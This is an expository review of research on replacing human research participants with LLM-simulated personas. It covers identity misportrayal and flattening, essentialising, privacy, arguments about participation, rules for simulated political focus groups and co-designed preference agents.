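Researchers need to stay in touch with the people a simulation represents in order to check it with them, but simulated people appeal partly because they make that contact seem unnecessary. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) quotes a company that advertises user research "without the users". Losing that contact is a particular risk for groups that the simulations misrepresent, and the Pew study found especially large errors for some groups, including Black adults.

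*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests how models answer when a prompt names an identity. The researchers compared written answers from 3,200 people in the United States with those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna in the summer of 2023. The 16 identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers per question from members of the group, 100 from outsiders imitating a member, and 100 from each model.

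### Speaking about a group or as a member

In this study, misportrayal means that a persona sounds more like an outsider imitating a group than like a member of it. This probably happens because people writing online rarely mention which groups they belong to. A blind person writing about immigration usually has no reason to mention being blind, so a model can't connect the post with blindness. The words "blind person" appear mostly in discussions of blind people, which may well be written by sighted people.

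Suppose outsiders write 80% of the passages that name a group, and members write the other 20%. If 60% of the outsiders' passages but only 20% of the members' passages describe the group's life as a constant struggle, a model that learned from this text perfectly would give that description 52% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Wang and colleagues tested for misportrayal using software that represents texts as numbers, with similar meanings close together. For each model answer, they found the nearest answer from a group member and the nearest imitation by an outsider, then compared the average distances. They repeated the comparison with five other measures. For the identities with the clearest results, the table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations. There were 24 comparisons for the question about life in American society (four models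 and six measures) and 48 for the two political questions.

| Identity | Life in American society | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | – | 26 of 48 |

When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Such misportrayal did not appear in tasks where identity made little difference to anyone's answers, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

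The counts somewhat overstate the evidence because all six measures analyse the same answers. Group members and outsiders also often gave similar answers, so a simulated answer closer to the outsiders' can be only slightly wrong. The problem also affects groups that are not marginalised. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, while others writing about them do mention it. They consider misportrayal more harmful for disabled people because others have long spoken for them. For example, relatives and carers of autistic people have promoted medical treatment when autistic people preferred accommodation and less stigma.

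### Why the answers are too alike

All four models also gave less varied answers than people in the groups did on nearly every measure. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five answer categories. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. Non-binary participants described more varied experiences, and one used both "he" and "they". The category counts are not fully comparable because participants classified their own answers, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers. However, measures based directly on the text gave similar results.

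Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. Suppose 70% of a group's members would write answer A and 30% answer B, and a model gives A the probability q. The usual penalty in pre-training, called cross-entropy, is on average

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.61 when q is 0.7 and 1.39 when q is 0.99, so pre-training discourages a model from dropping the minority answer. All four models had also been post-trained, which is a more likely cause given the earlier results for OLMo 2. Wang and colleagues also suspect that post-training made the GPT models especially uniform.

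### Treating identity as fixed

Essentialising means treating an identity as a fixed characteristic that determines what someone is like. A prompt that gives only an identity makes this more likely, because the model has nothing else to base an answer on. GPT-4's replies to a friend's social media post used greetings such as "Hey girl!" when it answered as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

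Researchers sometimes use identity prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, so Wang and colleagues tested whether this requires demographic labels. They asked models about topics such as chatbots in therapy and replaced the labels with political leanings, personality types, star signs or random personal details. Every model could produce its widest range of answers without demographic labels. Researchers who only want variety can therefore avoid the risk that identity prompts make readers think in essentialist terms, although the test didn't measure whether the prompts have that effect.

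Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, extend the objection to any persona that stays the same in every situation. They cite psychological research showing that behaviour varies more within one person across situations than between people. A resident who ignores a flood warning from the city may leave at once when a neighbour knocks, and a persona described as "distrusts authorities" misses this. Harry and Feng offer a proof, which depends on two assumptions, that no fixed persona can reproduce such individual reactions. The conclusion would not seem to apply to a persona that separately described how someone responds to officials and to neighbours. Their alternative, which first selects the identity that a situation brings out, came closer to human variation but failed to reproduce the main finding of a real study on recruiting patients for clinical trials.

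### Remedies and newer models

Wang and colleagues tried replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because online text is more often linked to its author's name than to a stated identity. This usually brought answers closer to those of Black men and women, though differences remained, and it helped less for White people. Names would not work for identities they don't reveal, such as a disability. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its wording more varied, but its answers became nonsense before they varied in meaning as much as people's do.

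Newer models still have related problems. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared eight models with people on three tasks and found that none reproduced the variety found among people. Larger versions of one model exaggerated personality differences more, and extra training on personas made the simulated population narrower. Stereotypes can also differ between models. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1's partisan personas were stereotypically hostile to the other party, while Gemini's stereotypically favoured their own.

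In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested 11 open models and three commercial ones on American survey data. Each model received eight of a respondent's earlier answers, with or without up to 15 demographic facts. They use "flattening" to mean differences between groups that are too small, whereas Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, a different team, use it to mean too little variety within a group. When given both the answers and the demographic facts, the typical open model produced group differences about a fifth as large as the human ones, and it missed 55% of the real differences in the Pew data. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the 11 open models put atheists higher.

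This seems to conflict with earlier findings that personas exaggerate group differences. The type of question matters, because the typical model reproduced 76% of differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. The team also used the models' probabilities for every option instead of a single chosen answer, which may have made near-unanimous groups less common. Larger models did better, but even the best reproduced only about 60% of the differences in the Pew data. A statistical model trained on other respondents' answers reproduced 82%.

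Wang, Shan and Ku then paired each respondent's answers with someone else's demographic profile. In reality, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The models' predictions for these two income groups differed by 51 points when grouped by assigned income, but by only 2 points when grouped by actual income. This is strong evidence of something close to essentialising, since the income label affected the predictions more than the person's own answers did.

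The problem extends beyond the United States. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* compared GPT models' estimates of the average person's values in 48 countries with survey responses from 93,198 people. The models overestimated concern about care and underestimated concern about purity. According to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the models stereotype non-Western populations in predictable ways.

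### The argument for substitution

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that explore replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data and six protecting participants from harm. These are reasons to want a substitute, but showing that a simulation may replace people requires three premises:

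1. The simulation is accurate enough for the purpose.
2. The purpose requires only information about what people would say.
3. People lose nothing by not being asked.

**Accuracy.** The results of Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson count against this premise when identity shapes the answer, especially when the question is about the group's own life. They count less against it for tasks such as labelling toxic messages, and Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be permissible for a dataset that would be too expensive to label by hand. Future models may be more accurate, so an objection based only on errors could stop applying.

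Agnew and colleagues argue that participation, besides providing information, serves representation, which means responding to people's interests, and inclusion, which means giving them power. Suppose a city asks blind residents where to put new pedestrian crossings. A persona can suggest locations, but a resident can also say that the city is asking the wrong question because parked scooters block the pavements, and can return next month to ask why nothing has changed. A better persona might mention the scooters too, but it could not hold the city to account.

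The premise is much more plausible when a company wants to know which toothpaste will sell best. Agnew and colleagues would object that even market research requires understanding, because researchers interpret an answer partly by imagining themselves in the participant's place. They compare a language model to an alien who wanders into a laboratory and presses a button on a preference scale. The researcher cannot tell whether the alien prefers anything. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation of its choice as a human explanation. It is a weaker objection to forecasting, because a company needs no shared experience with the model to check whether simulated rankings predict sales.

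Human participants can refuse consent, withhold information, complain, and report an unethical project to a regulator or journalist. Agnew and colleagues point out that replacing them with simulated people removes these powers or transfers them to the developers. This is especially troubling when the simulation is supposed to include a marginalised group, because the group appears in the data but gains no influence.

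People can also lose privacy. In the Pew data that Wang, Shan and Ku used, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, the eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and the two combined singled out 90%. A person can therefore become identifiable to a model's operator without agreeing to this new use of their answers.

How much people lose when a simulation replaces them depends on what they would have gained from being asked. A tenant with a right to be heard before a demolition has far more influence to lose than someone filling in a marketing survey. Agnew and colleagues recognise that much "participation" is shallow and that some communities may want to give up their role, and they recommend asking those communities.

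### When people cannot be asked

Some questions could harm the people who answer them. One proposal in the review would use simulations to study what to say to someone who is suicidal. Agnew and colleagues accept that the practical limitations of current models do not undermine the motive of avoiding such harm. A simulation could help researchers discard obviously bad wording without exposing anyone to it. But its results are hard to check, because researchers cannot safely ask the people it imitates. People who have recovered from such a crisis and agree to help would often be a better source.

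Another common defence is that personas used only in a pilot study replace nobody if real participants answer the final questions. Wang and colleagues consider such uses easier to justify. But the pilot can still influence what those participants see. If researchers drop a proposal because of the personas' responses, blind participants may never see it, even if blind people would have liked it.

The most practical defence of simulation is that without it there would often be no consultation at all, so it is unfair to compare a cheap simulation with an ideal public meeting that nobody will fund. But whether a simulation is better than no consultation depends on the group. When the models tested by Wang, Shan and Ku showed a clear difference between income groups, the direction was wrong less than 10% of the time. For ethnic origin, it was wrong almost half the time, so a council relying on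 it would do little better than chance.

A simulation can also make matters worse by making a decision look as if it has public support, and funders may decline to pay for a consultation because a cheap substitute exists. The student delegate who feared that personas would replace a wider range of invited people had a similar worry. An organisation that cannot consult anyone could use personas to list possible concerns, provided it says plainly that it consulted nobody.

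### When a party may simulate a focus group

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for when political parties may use simulated focus groups. The party first decides what the focus group is for. If it wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, it must use a human group, however low the stakes. If it only wants to compare messages or test a strategy, it may use a simulation, but the requirements are stricter the more harm a mistake could do.

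Suppose a party is preparing a campaign on disability benefits. The table applies the rules to four tasks.

| Task | Risk | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what disabled voters consider a fair assessment, and why | Any | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |
| Cut 20 slogans to five for an internal discussion | Low | Personas, which need not be based on data about real voters |
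| Choose the wording of an information sheet that is easy to revise | Medium | Personas based on real data, preferably corrected by a quick check with people |
| Choose national advertisements | High | A simulation corrected with human input, then tests with real people before launch |

The rules are sensible about the advertisements but may be too lenient about the slogans. As with a pilot study, no voter would ever see the 15 rejected slogans. Similarly, in an invented campaign that Novelli and colleagues use to illustrate their proposal, simulated voters show little interest in one of three messages, and the account of the later live groups mentions only the other two. The party could reduce this risk by holding the human focus group first and by showing later groups a few randomly chosen rejected slogans.

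Novelli and colleagues also worry that a party faction could rerun a simulation until it got the result it wanted, and that staff who rarely listen to voters could lose the skill of interpreting what they say. The researchers concede that a party with no tradition of voter research might gain from some cheap evidence. They would ban using simulations to design attacks aimed at another party's voters, to discourage people from voting or to refine disinformation.

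Simulations could affect public debate even if every party followed these rules. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that politicians will learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it to the public as fact. Stromer-Galley adds that human focus groups never captured public opinion perfectly either.

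### Trusting an agent one helped to design

Agnew and colleagues suggest that substitution could become more acceptable if the people concerned helped set the agenda and supervised their substitutes. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tested a version of this idea with 12 people in the United Kingdom, who each helped design an agent to represent their preferences about household energy.

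The participants completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned their answers into a description. In an interview, they corrected the description, compared their answers about three scenarios with their agent's, and refined the agent where the answers clearly differed. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about new scenarios.

Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The new answers were less encouraging. Some agents agreed with the people they represented on almost everything, and others on almost nothing. The agents expressed strong views more often than people did and never chose a neutral option, which people sometimes did. Every agent that took the opposite side from its person on slowing electric car charging when renewable generation was low supported doing so. People worried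 about needing the car urgently, while the agents focused on benefits to the electricity grid.

Fell argues that helping to design an agent may lead people to trust it too much. The participants had mostly seen answers they could improve, and had not seen how their agents answered the new questions. They may also have valued the agent more because they had helped make it, or mistaken general statements for personal insight. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own. One participant thought poorer households should have to use power at cheaper times. The agent's answer included how hard this could be for those households, and the participant then said the agent had captured "everything that I would want".

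The study was small and had no comparison group of people who didn't help make their agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Some disagreements may also reflect people changing their minds about an unfamiliar subject. Even so, the results reveal a weakness in relying on each person's approval, because participants saw only their own agent and could not notice that all the agents leaned the same way. Before asking people to approve their agents, designers should show them how the agents answered questions not used in the design, and how the agents' answers as a group compare with those of the people they represent.
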